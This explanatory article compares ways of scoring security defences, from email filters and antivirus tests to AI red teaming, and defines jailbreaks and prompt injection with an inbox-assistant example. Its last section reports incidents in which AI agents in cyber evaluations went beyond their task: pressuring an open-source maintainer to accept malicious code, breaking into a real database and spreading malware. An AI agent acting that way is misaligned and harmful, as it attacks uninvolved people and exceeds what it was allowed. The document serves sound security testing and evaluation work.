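# Testing defences against rare, targeted attacks in computer security and AI red teaming

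## Bulk attacks, targeted attacks and the catch rate

Security testers judge a defence, such as an email filter, an antivirus program or the safeguards around an AI model, by attacking it and counting how many of the attacks it stops. They usually report the result as a single percentage, the catch rate, which depends almost entirely on the most numerous attacks. An attack built for a single company or person hardly changes it, although such an attack can do far more harm than an ordinary one. Testers therefore disagree about which attacks a test should contain. This section begins with email, where both kinds of attack are familiar and the numbers are large.

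A bulk attack goes to many victims, and the attacker spends little effort on each. A targeted attack is one that the attacker prepares for one victim, organisation or system, at a cost for each target. Chatham House's *What is a cyberattack?* (2022) gives as its targeted example Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's nuclear systems. Its untargeted example is phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) that trawls vast numbers of addresses. *Cyber security for business*, a guide for firms in Northern Ireland, draws the line by motive instead: an attack is targeted if the attacker has a specific interest in the business, or if someone has paid for the attack. Motive and effort mostly go together. For testing, effort is the more useful criterion, because a filter cannot see a motive. A stock scam that someone sends to one hated firm looks to the filter like every other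 copy of that scam. (Machine-learning researchers also use "targeted attack" for forcing a classifier to give a chosen label, which is a different matter.)

An attack on a prominent person is not necessarily targeted. In 2011, Hillary Clinton's personal account received an email about a New York parking ticket, which some media reported could have been a Russian attempt aimed at her. Grooten (2015), in *VBSpam comparative review September 2015*, thought it fairly clear that nobody had singled her out, and likened her address to billions of others.

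### Google's count of phishing campaigns

In August 2019, Bursztein and Oliveira of Google reported in *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* that Gmail blocked more than 100 million phishing emails a day, and that many of the campaigns targeted only a few dozen people. The slides of their conference talk, *Deconstructing the phishing campaigns that target Gmail users*, sort phishing into three tiers by volume and sophistication. Bulk phishing is automated and reaches thousands of people or organisations, boutique phishing is made by hand for a few dozen, and spear phishing targets specific individuals and organisations. A bulk campaign lasted 13 hours, but a boutique campaign lasted only seven minutes, which leaves a filter very little time to learn from the first copies.

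The boutique tier falls between bulk and targeted attacks, because the attacker writes the message carefully but spreads that effort over a few dozen recipients. The two-way split simplifies a scale of effort per victim.

In a later Google study, *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) examined 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that Gmail had flagged over five months of 2020. The largest tenth of phishing campaigns accounted for 76% of the phishing emails. The team tracked a campaign only if it reached at least 50 users in a week, so the figures would exclude one aimed at two dozen people. The team also counted an email as phishing only if it contained a link that Google had identified as a phishing page, so plain written requests for money were not counted.

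Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that the company detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026, or about 84 million a day. Microsoft's and Google's daily figures can't be used to show a trend, because the two companies monitor different mailboxes and count differently.

### How testers score a defence

Testers run a test set of attacks and harmless items through the defence and record which items it blocks. They need reliable knowledge of which items are attacks, called ground truth. The catch rate, also called the detection or protection rate, is the share of attacks that the defence blocks. A filter that blocked every email would have a catch rate of 100%, so testers also count false alarms, or false positives, which are harmless items that the defence blocks.

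The testing firm Virus Bulletin uses these counts to rank email filters in a regular published comparison. For *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 99,011 emails through eleven products over 16 days in May 2026. Of these, 97,781 were spam, 1,177 were legitimate messages and 53 were newsletters. The final score is the catch rate minus five times the false-alarm rate, in which a newsletter counts as a fifth of an ordinary message. To be certified, a product needs at least 98 points and acceptable delivery speed. Eight of the eleven scored between 99.898 and 99.988.

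Under that formula, one wrongly blocked legitimate email lowers a product's score by about 0.42 points, as much as roughly 410 missed spam messages. Users who lose real mail will probably find that reasonable. But a well-prepared targeted attack can look very much like ordinary business correspondence, and when a message could plausibly be legitimate, a filter scores better by letting it through. A product with no false alarms could miss about 1,950 spam messages and still reach 98 points.

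Virus Bulletin also reports separate rates for emails with malicious attachments and for those with links to phishing or malware sites. Testers use the term "stratum" for a group that they sample and score separately. The rate for a stratum can differ a good deal from the overall rate. For example, the open-source filter Rspamd stopped 68.0% of all spam but only 54.8% of the phishing. Virus Bulletin has no stratum for targeted attacks, although Răileanu and Luca describe individual messages that were hard to catch, including one that probably came from a hijacked business account.

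Other testers score products differently. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, in its *Anti-Phishing Certification Test 2026* (2026), used 275 phishing addresses and required a product to block 85% of them, so a product could miss 41 and pass. Microsoft (2026) compared its own email filter with competitors' by counting the high-severity threats that each product missed per 1,000 users. This measure emphasises serious misses over the volume of blocked mail. However, Microsoft is grading its own product, and its post does not explain what makes a threat high-severity.

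### The same measure in AI red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it with permission. When the system is a language model, the attack is usually text. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to a prompt, that a user writes to attack the model and that gets it to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act for the attacker. The user is more often the victim of a prompt injection than the attacker. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's inbox might read a hidden instruction and send a private file to a stranger.

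Jailbreaks and prompt injections both come in bulk and targeted forms. Thousands of people can paste the same jailbreak from a forum, while an attacker who wants something from one bank may study that bank's assistant and write an injection only for it.

Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The catch rate is the share that fail, so if 3% of attempts succeed, the defence stopped 97%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats this as an ordinary classification problem, in which a chatbot's responses are either benign or jailbreaks. Its measures include recall, which is the same as the catch rate, and missed positives.

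The conversion works only if both figures count single attempts, and published success rates often do not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies generally count goals, and some treat a goal as met if any one of many tries succeeds. Suppose each try at a certain request has a 1% chance of success. Over 392 tries, the number one study allowed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Testers could therefore report a success rate of 1% or 98% for the same model and request, depending on whether they count tries or goals.

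The rate depends just as much on which attacks went into the test. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of a probability over an assumed distribution of attack goals, and argue that studies should state that distribution. They examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they found one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) points out that a high success rate can also come from many versions of much the same attack.

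### What the overall rate hides

Suppose that a defence faces several types of attack. Write s for the share of all attacks that belong to a type, and c for the catch rate on that type. The overall catch rate C is then

C = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Each type counts in proportion to its share. If the shares follow the number of people or machines that meet each attack, this is volume weighting, which antivirus testers call prevalence weighting.

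Suppose the defence faces 1,000,000 attacks, of which 100 are targeted. It stops 99.9% of the bulk attacks and 20% of the targeted ones.

| Type | Attacks | Share | Catch rate | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | 999,900 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 998,900 | 1,000 |
| Targeted | 100 | 0.01% | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.89% | 998,920 | 1,080 |

The overall rate is 0.9999 × 99.9% + 0.0001 × 20%, or 99.89%. If the defence stopped every targeted attack, the overall rate would rise to 99.90%. If it stopped none of them, the rate would be 0.01 percentage points lower than that, which still rounds to 99.89%.

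A developer can improve the score more easily by catching more bulk attacks than by catching more targeted ones. Raising the catch rate on bulk attacks from 99.9% to 99.908% adds as much to the score as stopping all 80 of the targeted attacks that now get through. Effort can therefore drift toward bulk attacks even if everyone acts in good faith.

Targeted attacks make up one in 10,000 of the attacks here, but about one in 14 of the misses. Somebody who read through the 1,080 misses would notice them, provided that anyone knew about those misses. A test set may contain too few targeted attacks for anyone to notice. If testers drew as many attacks at random from this stream as Virus Bulletin had spam messages, they could expect about ten targeted ones. In a sample of 275, they would most likely have none.

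The shares in this example are invented, but the high overall rate is realistic. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At exactly 99.9%, about 14 million unwanted messages a day would still get through, though the true number may be much lower because 99.9% is only a lower bound. An overall rate that high is compatible with almost any catch rate for targeted attacks.

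### Rare, new and targeted

"Rare", "new" and "targeted" describe different properties of an attack, though people often use the words interchangeably. A test that samples for one property can miss attacks that have the others.

An attack is rare if it makes up a small share of the attacks on a given defence. Business email compromise, in which someone poses as a colleague or business partner to get money or information, is rare by this definition. Microsoft counted roughly 16 million such emails in the quarter that had 7.6 billion phishing emails. Most were not visibly tailored to anyone, and between 87% and 92% of the opening messages each month were generic, such as asking whether the recipient was at their desk. Conversely, targeted attacks need not be rare for everyone. They may be a regular part of the mail at a ministry or a newspaper, even if they are a tiny share of what a large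 provider handles.

How rare targeted attacks are also depends on whether one counts campaigns or emails. Duo, a security company, reported from the 2019 talk that targeted phishing was more common than bulk campaigns. That is more plausible for campaigns than for emails, because a few large campaigns produce so much of the volume. Small campaigns are not necessarily targeted. According to Google's summary of the 2020 study, attackers sent emails based on one template to 100 to 1,000 people on average, and these small campaigns together produced over 100 million emails in one week.

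An attack is new if it has not been used against the defence before. Bursztein and Oliveira found that 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocked were new variations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, Bursztein explained in the talk that attackers had mostly tweaked their messages so that they were not exactly the same. Google's security whitepaper for business customers reports that 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from day to day. A copy of a bulk attack that a program has altered is new, but it is not targeted. A test made up of such copies is useful for measuring whether a filter can recognise variations, but it does not measure whether the filter can spot an email that someone wrote for one accountant, which may rely on a very old trick.

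Personal details in an email don't prove that the attack is targeted. Microsoft observed a scripted scam that reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours on 1 June 2026. Software filled in personal details for each message, so the emails differed from one another. It was still a bulk attack, because the sender put almost no effort into each recipient.

### Four views on choosing test attacks

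The formula for the overall rate works for any set of attacks and any shares, so it can't be used to decide which attacks belong in the test. There are four main views on that question.

The most established approach is to choose attacks by reach, so that a test resembles what most users encounter, and weighting them by volume is an advantage. Critics of this approach would choose attacks by considering who would want to attack this particular system and how much a success would harm its owner. They may prefer consequence weighting, which counts each attack in proportion to the harm a miss would cause. Other testers look for the worst case and see little use in percentages of any kind. They use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence and revise after each failure, to find out whether anything gets through. A fourth approach, statistical estimation of rare failures,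 still aims to produce a rate but tries to measure failures too infrequent for an ordinary test set to contain.

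## The case for weighting attacks by how many people they reach

Volume weighting turns a test score into an estimate of how many users will meet an attack that the defence misses. Its supporters want a score to describe the risk to a large population, and a malicious file that nobody meets adds nothing to that risk. From 2009, Microsoft became the best-known advocate of this view in antivirus testing. Its efforts led to a published calculation that shows how little an attack on a single victim can count towards a score.

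Suppose that r machines meet a certain attack, and that each infection does harm h. If a product misses the attack, the expected harm is r × h, and the product's total is the sum of r × h over everything it misses. If h is roughly the same for every attack, volume weighting ranks products by the harm they let through, as consequence weighting does. The two methods differ only where some attacks do much more harm per victim than others.

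### Microsoft's complaint about antivirus tests

Traditional antivirus tests counted every malicious file equally. In a set of 100 files, each was worth 1% of the score, whether it had infected a million computers or none.

In July 2009, Microsoft proposed that testers use telemetry, the data that security software sends back from users' machines, to find out which files people actually encountered. *Rebuilding testing for the future*, a 2008 proposal, had already included ranking attacks by telemetry and running different tests for different kinds of user. A member of a security forum summarised Microsoft's scheme in *Let telemetry be your guide, a proposal for security tests…*, a thread that ronjor opened in 2009. By that account, products would earn points for each piece of malware according to how often and how recently antivirus companies had seen it.

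The complaint was partly about incentives. In the abstract of a 2010 conference talk, Lee and Kuo of Microsoft described test sets made up mostly of files that were rare or absent on users' computers. To score well on such a test, a company has to spend its analysts' time on those files. Lee and Kuo thought this produced poorer detection rules, which protected few users and were more likely to block legitimate software by mistake.

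Some testers moved towards Microsoft's approach. From February 2010, AV-Comparatives tried to fill its test sets mainly with malware that was widespread at the time. Microsoft welcomed this in a June 2010 post, *Update on Telemetry Usage in Tests, Part 1*, and said the aim was to make tests more meaningful for the average consumer. It also said that testers were using telemetry mostly to exclude files, because too few companies shared enough data to show which files were important.

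The disagreement became public in January 2013, when two Microsoft products failed to win certification from AV-Test, a German testing institute. Both had blocked 78% of the newest malware, compared with an average of 92%, as The Register reported in *AV-Test boss dismisses Microsoft criticism of malware test results* (2013). Microsoft's Joe Blackbird replied that the malware they missed in the test had affected only 0.0033% of the company's customers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Security Essentials Fluffs Malware Test; Microsoft Goes on the Warpath* (2013), he also said Microsoft had missed 9% of a set of 216,000 recent files, and that its customers had never encountered 94% of the missed files. By that account, Microsoft missed about 19,400 files, and about 1,200 of them had reached its customers.

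Andreas Marx, who ran AV-Test, noted that many malicious websites gave every visitor a slightly different version of the same program. A single file might therefore reach only one person, while its family, the programs sharing its origin, reached a great many. AV-Test picked recent files from the important families, regardless of how many people each file reached. Marx called such attacks "somehow targeted", but they are bulk attacks, since the attacker spends almost nothing on each visitor, and they looked rare because each file was counted separately.

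In August of the following year, Blackbird set out a new scoring method to deal with this problem (Microsoft, 2014). He wrote that if each file were weighted only by its own reach, a large malware family that kept changing its files would almost disappear from the score. He proposed a second weight, for the reach of the whole family, to correct this.

### The 2013 customer-impact calculation

By then Microsoft had already paid for a trial of the method. AV-Comparatives' *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Test* (2014) applied it to the results of a September 2013 test that used 129,253 malicious files, without running the products again. Microsoft looked up how many computers had encountered the files each product missed between July and December 2013. Its telemetry showed about 1.37 million encounters with the test files, or roughly 11 per file.

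The calculation has four steps:

1. For each family f, divide the number of computers that met the family by the number that met any serious malware. This is the family weight, w.
2. For each product, count the machines that met the files of that family that the product missed. Call this count m.
3. Multiply w by m for each family and add up the results.
4. Divide by the same sum for all the files in the test, where M is the number of machines that met the test's files from that family.

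The result is the product's customer impact:

customer impact = Σ(w_f × m_f) ÷ Σ(w_f × M_f)

The last step normalises the impact, so that a product that missed nothing would have an impact of 0 and one that missed everything would have an impact of 1. AV-Comparatives multiplied this figure by 1,000 and presented it as the number of machines missed out of 1,000. The figure is a share of the weighted encounters in the test, and it does not predict how many computers in every thousand will be infected.

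The table gives seven of the 21 products.

| Product | Files missed | Customer impact, as machines per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| Sophos | 1.8% | 0.30 |
| F-Secure | 0.3% | 2.03 |
| Bitdefender | 0.5% | 3.33 |
| Microsoft | 9.9% | 3.56 |
| Emsisoft | 0.5% | 3.58 |
| AhnLab | 9.5% | 30.57 |

Microsoft missed a larger share of the files than any other product, and about 20 times as many as Bitdefender. After weighting, its customer impact was only 7% higher than Bitdefender's. It ranked 16th of 21, just ahead of Emsisoft, which used Bitdefender's engine.

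Other pairs did switch order. Sophos missed six times as many files as F-Secure, but its impact was only about a seventh of F-Secure's. AhnLab and Microsoft missed nearly the same share of files, but AhnLab's impact was more than eight times as high, presumably because the files it missed were more widespread. Anyone who chose between these products by the share of files missed would have learned rather little about the risk from common malware.

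Two years later, weighting clearly reversed the order of Microsoft and Bitdefender in AV-Comparatives' *Supplementary Report to the File Detection Test of September 2015* (2015), which Microsoft also commissioned. Microsoft missed 8.6% of the 166,522 files and Bitdefender missed 0.2%, but after weighting, Microsoft scored 99.0% and Bitdefender 98.7%.

### What happens to an attack on one victim

The 2013 formula multiplies two measures of reach, the family weight and the number of machines that encountered the missed files. A family that is rare by one measure will usually be rare by the other, so the formula penalises its rarity twice.

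Suppose that 10 million computers encountered serious malware. Family A reached 20% of them and family B reached 0.2%. Computers encountered the test's files from family A 50,000 times and those from family B 500 times. Missing all of A adds 0.2 × 50,000, or 10,000, to the sum in step 3. Missing all of B adds 0.002 × 500, or 1, so B counts 10,000 times less than A although it is 100 times rarer by each measure.

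A product that missed every file from family B adds 1 to the sum, and its misses reached 500 machines. A product that missed only a few files from family A adds 20, although those files reached only 100 machines. The formula therefore ranks the first product well ahead, even though its misses reached more people. The argument for volume weighting is about how many people meet a missed attack, so it supports counting an attack in direct proportion to its reach, not this result.

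An attack on one victim would have almost no effect on the sum. Its family weight would be one in 10 million and its machine count would be 1, so missing it would add 0.0000001. Family A would count 100 billion times as much. Even if attacks were weighted only in proportion to the number of machines they reached, the single victim would count as one machine against A's 50,000, far too little to affect anyone's ranking.

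AV-Comparatives acknowledged in its introduction that some malware may target a specific company or group of users and pose less of a risk to others. That is a good reason to give such malware little weight when estimating the risk to the average user. A targeted company would presumably want a score that weights it differently.

The 2015 method removed the double penalty. Microsoft sorted the families into four bands by reach and gave each band a share of the score equal to its share of all encounters. It then divided each band's share among its families in proportion to their reach, and each family's share among its files in the same way. A family 100 times rarer than another in the same band now counted about 100 times less, with some adjustments for small families of files. This is much closer to the original argument, and an attack on one company would still have almost no effect on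 the score.

Microsoft made an exception for files it had no data on. In 2013 it gave them the average impact of the low-prevalence files in the test, and in 2015 the average family weight. An attack on one victim could therefore count for more if Microsoft had never seen it than if Microsoft had seen it once.

### How far to trust the calculation

Microsoft paid for the 2013 analysis, supplied the data, calculated the scores and asked AV-Comparatives to include only products that took part in its main public tests in both 2013 and 2014. Microsoft's product then looked much better than before. That is a reason for caution, but 15 competitors still ranked ahead of it, and AV-Comparatives published the method in enough detail for others to criticise it.

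The choice of data is a more serious concern, because the counts came only from computers that ran Microsoft's protection and whose users had agreed to share information. In ronjor's forum thread of 2009, a member called kwismer objected that a company's telemetry would give weight only to the widespread threats it could detect. Microsoft partly conceded this in its 2010 post, which called a single source insufficient and quoted a saying among people who collect telemetry: "You can only see what you're looking for." Yet Microsoft (2014) dismissed some poor test results because the malware appeared nowhere in its data from a billion PCs. That could mean that nobody had encountered the malware, or that Microsoft's software had not recognised it.

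The 2013 analysis partly answers kwismer's objection. Microsoft collected early-warning signals about suspicious behaviour as well as confirmed detections, so it had counts for many of the files its product had missed. The stand-in average for low-prevalence files covered the rest. But Microsoft had missed about 12,800 files, and if some of those without data were widespread, the average would understate its customer impact. The published figures don't show how large this error might be.

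Family names also caused a problem in 2015. Microsoft's software gives some unrelated malware programs the same generic name, and AV-Comparatives explained that these names counted for very little in the score even when computers often encountered malware with those names. This may be why Peals and Skeeyah, the two names with the most encounters (about 4 million computers each), were not among the ten that affected the score most.

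AV-Comparatives called the 2013 report a prototype meant to start a debate, and encouraged other companies to contribute their data. But it did not fully adopt Microsoft's reasoning. In *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2014), its March appendix on false alarms, it refused to rate products by the supposed prevalence of their false alarms. One of its reasons was that a product with many false alarms was also more likely to produce them on widely used files, so mistakes on rare files can be a warning of mistakes on common ones.

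A product that misses many rare malware files today may likewise miss a common one next month, before anyone has studied it. This was a large part of why AV-Test used files that were only minutes old. Some vendors blamed their low scores on malware that was not prevalent. AV-Comparatives rejected this excuse, pointing out that vendors later added detection for the missed files, which had turned up in the field. Scores weighted by past reach show how well a product handles threats that have already spread, but they are weaker evidence of how it will handle the next one.

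By 2016 AV-Comparatives had built volume weighting into its test. *File Detection Test September 2016* (2016) used Microsoft's telemetry to include more files from more prevalent families. Twelve of the 19 products detected 99.9% of the files, and Microsoft's came last with 99.0%. In Microsoft's *Does prevalence matter?* (2015), Holly Stewart had warned that weighting by prevalence could leave vendors with very similar scores. Microsoft later reported that its product had missed two of 5,680 files in AV-Test's round of March and April 2018. Once most products stop nearly all common malware, a volume-weighted score can show a buyer that a product is adequate, but it does little to help them choose among the good ones.

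### Why common threats deserve the weight

None of this refutes the main argument, that common threats do most of the damage to most people. Microsoft (2013) reported that 0.17% of its customers encountered a missed threat or an infection in September 2013. Its products then covered about 150 million machines, so if each machine was one customer, that was about 255,000 people. One malware family, Sefnit, accounted for 44% of the active infections the company detected, although in a normal month no family exceeded 6%. Analysts who worked out how to stop Sefnit would have helped far more people than analysts who spent the month on thousands of files that nobody had encountered.

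The weights in the 2015 analysis were similarly concentrated. Three families determined 38% of the score and ten determined about 62%. A vendor with limited staff could use these weights to decide which families to work on first.

Missing a targeted attack is worse than missing a common one only if the targeted attack does far more harm per victim. Suppose that a product misses a common malicious program that infects 10,000 home computers, and each infection costs its victim $200 in lost time and money, for a total of $2 million. Missing an attack on one company would be worse only if it cost that company more than $2 million. A serious theft or a long shutdown could easily do so, but most attacks that reach one person will not, and a test that treated every rare file as a potential disaster would mislead people badly. The case for volume weighting is strongest for home users, whose losses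 from one infection are likely to be roughly similar.

A weighted score also depends on whose encounters are counted. The 2015 analysis gave separate results for individual countries. AVG, which had the lowest weighted score, had a risk of missed malware of 10,665 in 100,000 worldwide but 46,066 in 100,000 in Portugal. An organisation could go further and weight attacks by how often similar organisations meet them. Stewart mentioned that people at a conference had suggested separate figures for businesses and for particular industries. She also acknowledged that antivirus tests typically left out highly targeted threats, so no choice of weights could have brought them into the score. Testers have to measure directly whether a product's record on common malware predicts how it handles targeted attacks.

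### Safety scores for AI models

AI developers face much the same choice when they test whether a model responds safely. They often report the results in a system card, a document released with a new model. A common score is the share of a large set of written prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, that the model handled acceptably. If every prompt counts equally, the score resembles a traditional antivirus test, and Microsoft's complaint applies to it, because the set may be full of requests that hardly any user makes.

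A developer can instead grade a random sample of real conversations. Requests appear in the sample roughly as often as users make them, so the score is already volume weighted. Suppose a model holds 10 million conversations a day and reviewers find a harmful response in 20 of a random sample of 100,000. The developer can estimate that about 2,000 conversations a day contain a harmful response. If reviewers find only 10 such conversations in a sample of the same size from the next version, the developer has some evidence that fewer users are getting harmful responses, though neither number measures how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

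Scores based on ordinary use are probably the best way to measure what a typical user experiences. They help a developer notice when an update has made the model worse and see which problems affect the most people. They can also show how often the model refuses harmless requests, which a set of only harmful prompts cannot do. Prompt sets are better for measuring performance on subjects that come up too rarely in a random sample. A developer can combine the two by using written prompts to measure the failure rate for each type of request, then weighting each rate by how common that type is in real use, much as Microsoft combined test results with family weights. This also meets Chouldechova and colleagues' demand that testers state which distribution of attacks a success rate refers to.

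The limits of antivirus telemetry also apply to samples of model use. Reviewers can only count the harmful responses they recognise, and they may miss a request that was carefully disguised as routine work. A sample from one month reflects the users and safeguards of that month, and attackers may behave differently once the safeguards change.

Targeted attacks, such as a prompt injection written for one bank's assistant, are the hardest case. If one conversation in a million contains a targeted attack, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A larger prompt set helps only if someone writes such attacks for it. Another 100,000 familiar jailbreaks would give a more precise estimate for that kind of attack but leave the bank's risk as uncertain as before.

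## The case for choosing attacks by attacker and stakes

Some testers design a test by asking who would want to attack the system, what those attackers want, and what the owner would lose if an attack succeeded. A large part of the test can then go to an attack that almost no other owner will ever face. This approach is common in work for banks and governments, which have a fair idea of who their enemies are.

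Its natural score uses consequence weighting. Suppose that a defence meets N attacks of several types. As before, s is a type's share of the attacks and c is the catch rate on it, and h is now the average harm from one miss of that type. Then

expected loss = N × [s₁(1 − c₁)h₁ + s₂(1 − c₂)h₂ + … + sₙ(1 − cₙ)hₙ]

### What the misses cost

The defence in the earlier example faced a million attacks and missed 1,000 bulk attacks and 80 targeted ones. Suppose a missed bulk attack costs its victim $100 and a missed targeted attack costs $1 million.

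| Type | Missed | Loss per miss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | 1,000 | $100 | $0.1 million |
| Targeted | 80 | $1 million | $80 million |
| All | 1,080 | | $80.1 million |

The 80 targeted attacks account for more than 99.8% of the loss. Stopping every attack would have prevented about $200 million in losses. The defence prevented about $120 million, so its consequence-weighted catch rate is 60%, compared with an ordinary catch rate of 99.89%.

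The weighting also changes what a developer should work on. Stopping 80 more bulk attacks would save $8,000, while stopping the 80 targeted ones would save $80 million.

These losses are invented, and a home user's would be very different. The testers described below rarely estimate the dollar loss from a missed attack. They mostly apply the argument when choosing which attacks to include.

### Copying known attackers

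SE Labs, a testing company in London, models its targeted attacks on groups that have attacked organisations before. For SE Labs' *Email Security Services* (2024), it sent 486 such attacks and 110 legitimate messages to three email services in July and August 2024. The testers chose the attacks in four steps:

1. They studied intelligence on what attackers had done over the last few years and picked six groups to imitate, including a criminal group that attacks financial firms and a Russia-based group that spies on embassies.
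2. They invented a company with regular suppliers and partners, so that a message could appear to come from a firm the company dealt with.
3. They divided the attacks into phishing, malware, business email compromise and social engineering (here, scams such as fake lottery wins and blackmail), and wrote several scenarios for each.
4. They made versions of each scenario that ranged from crude to highly convincing.

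SE Labs had introduced the last step in an earlier round. According to its *Tough test for email security services*, the testers replaced one fake FBI blackmail email with ten, each at a different level of sophistication, to find each service's breaking point. This suits attacks that vary in how much effort the attacker spends on each victim. If a filter stops the six crudest versions and misses the other four, its owner learns roughly how much effort an attacker needs to get through.

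Some of these messages are bulk attacks if judged by the effort they take. SE Labs classifies a badly spelled lottery scam as a targeted attack, but sending one takes almost no effort per victim. The more convincing versions are a better test of what a determined attacker could do.

In SE Labs' scoring, an email service earns ten points for blocking a threat and five if the threat lands in the junk folder, and loses ten if it reaches the inbox. The scoring is reversed for legitimate messages. The points do not depend on what the attack would have cost the victim. Of the 486 attacks, 300 were phishing and only 26 were business email compromise, so business email compromise makes up about 5% of the detection rate, although SE Labs warns against ignoring it in the report's introduction. If missing one of those 26 cost 20 times as much as missing any other attack, they would deserve more than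 half of the weight. A tester can therefore choose attacks by attacker and still produce a score that the most numerous type dominates.

### Fifteen attacks by hand

AV-Comparatives weights files by prevalence in its large malware tests. For its small *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), its staff instead built 15 attacks and ran each one by hand against eight consumer security products.

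The testers drew the attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The 15 cases form a grid that pairs each of five ways of getting in with each of three families of tools for controlling a computer remotely. The ways in are an email attachment, an emailed link, a stolen account, a trusted business partner and a removable drive. The grid covers the main combinations evenly, regardless of how often each occurs in the real world.

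An attack succeeds if it gives the attacker stable remote control of the computer. The product earns one point for each attack it prevents. The testers do not go on to steal or destroy anything, and they compare a good product to a burglar alarm, which should go off at the break-in, before anything is stolen. All 15 break-ins therefore count equally in the score, although the same break-in could cost a finance director's employer far more than it would cost a retired person.

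The testers also check that products don't score well by blocking everything. A product that blocks ordinary scripts or email attachments gets the lowest grade, however many attacks it prevents.

AV-Comparatives runs such a test on consumer software, noting that attackers may target the home computers of politicians, wealthy people or chief executives, sometimes as a way into a company. Most home users will never face an attack like this, and the testers describe the test as an addition to their large tests, not a replacement.

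### Intelligence on one bank

SE Labs and AV-Comparatives run the same attacks against every product, but each threat-led test of a bank is designed for that institution alone.

The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. It was meant to test whether a firm could withstand the attacks with the most potential to harm financial stability, "combining probability and impact", as one of the Bank's executive directors put it in eTeknix's *Bank of England Unveils New Framework to Defend Against Cyberattacks*. Multiplying probability by impact gives the expected loss described above, but the Bank counts harm to the wider economy as well as the firm's own losses.

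In the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participating firms, the work proceeds in this order:

1. The firm and its supervisors agree on the scope, which centres on the services whose failure would matter most.
2. An intelligence company investigates who is likely to attack this firm and how.
3. Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, turn that intelligence into scenarios and carry them out against the firm's live systems.
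4. The firm fixes the weaknesses and reviews the results with its supervisors.

In the second step, analysts describe each likely attacker's goals, capabilities and usual way of working, as set out in the Bank of England's *An Introduction to Cyber Threat Modelling*. If a bank handles large payments between other banks, for example, a criminal group might want to redirect a payment, while a hostile state might want to stop all payments. The two would target different systems and staff, so the bank would need a separate scenario for each. The Bank of England (2023) describes a "golden thread" that links the test to the threats, the firm's activities and the possible effect on the economy. For every attack, a tester should be able to say who would carry it out and what would happen if it worked.

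Some scenarios start with the attacker already inside the firm's network. In the foreword to the guide's 2024 edition, the Bank of England recommends simulating malicious insiders and compromised suppliers, because a firm's defences may be weaker inside its network than at its perimeter. A test that only counted blocked emails would not test those internal defences.

The European Central Bank's framework, TIBER-EU, works similarly. Analysts can start with a general report on who attacks each type of financial institution, then tailor it to the institution being tested. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years.

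### One software maintainer and 122 agent runs

AI testers can also choose one serious threat and have specialists build a test around it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this in 2026 after a routine evaluation went wrong. In this case the attackers were AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps on their own. The defence was the training that should keep an agent from attacking people unconnected to its task.

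AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
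| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 92% of the runs passed without incident, but Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. These figures don't show what the agents did. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured its human maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Other actions were milder. For instance, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that agents in five runs made their own attack tools reachable from the public internet.

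The total of 19 can overstate or understate the problem, because it gives a minor overstep the same weight as an attempt to deceive a stranger and counts several steps of one campaign separately. AISI said that most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, so weighting by actual losses would not have helped, and a tester has to estimate what could have happened. AISI rated each action by its potential for harm and noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, which makes sense only given how serious the worst case was, and resumed most testing around the beginning of October.

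Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports an even smaller rate in the company's own tests. In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six runs hit the same company, where the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. A developer could truthfully report that 99.996% of runs were free of break-ins, but three organisations would still have to deal with the break-ins that did happen.

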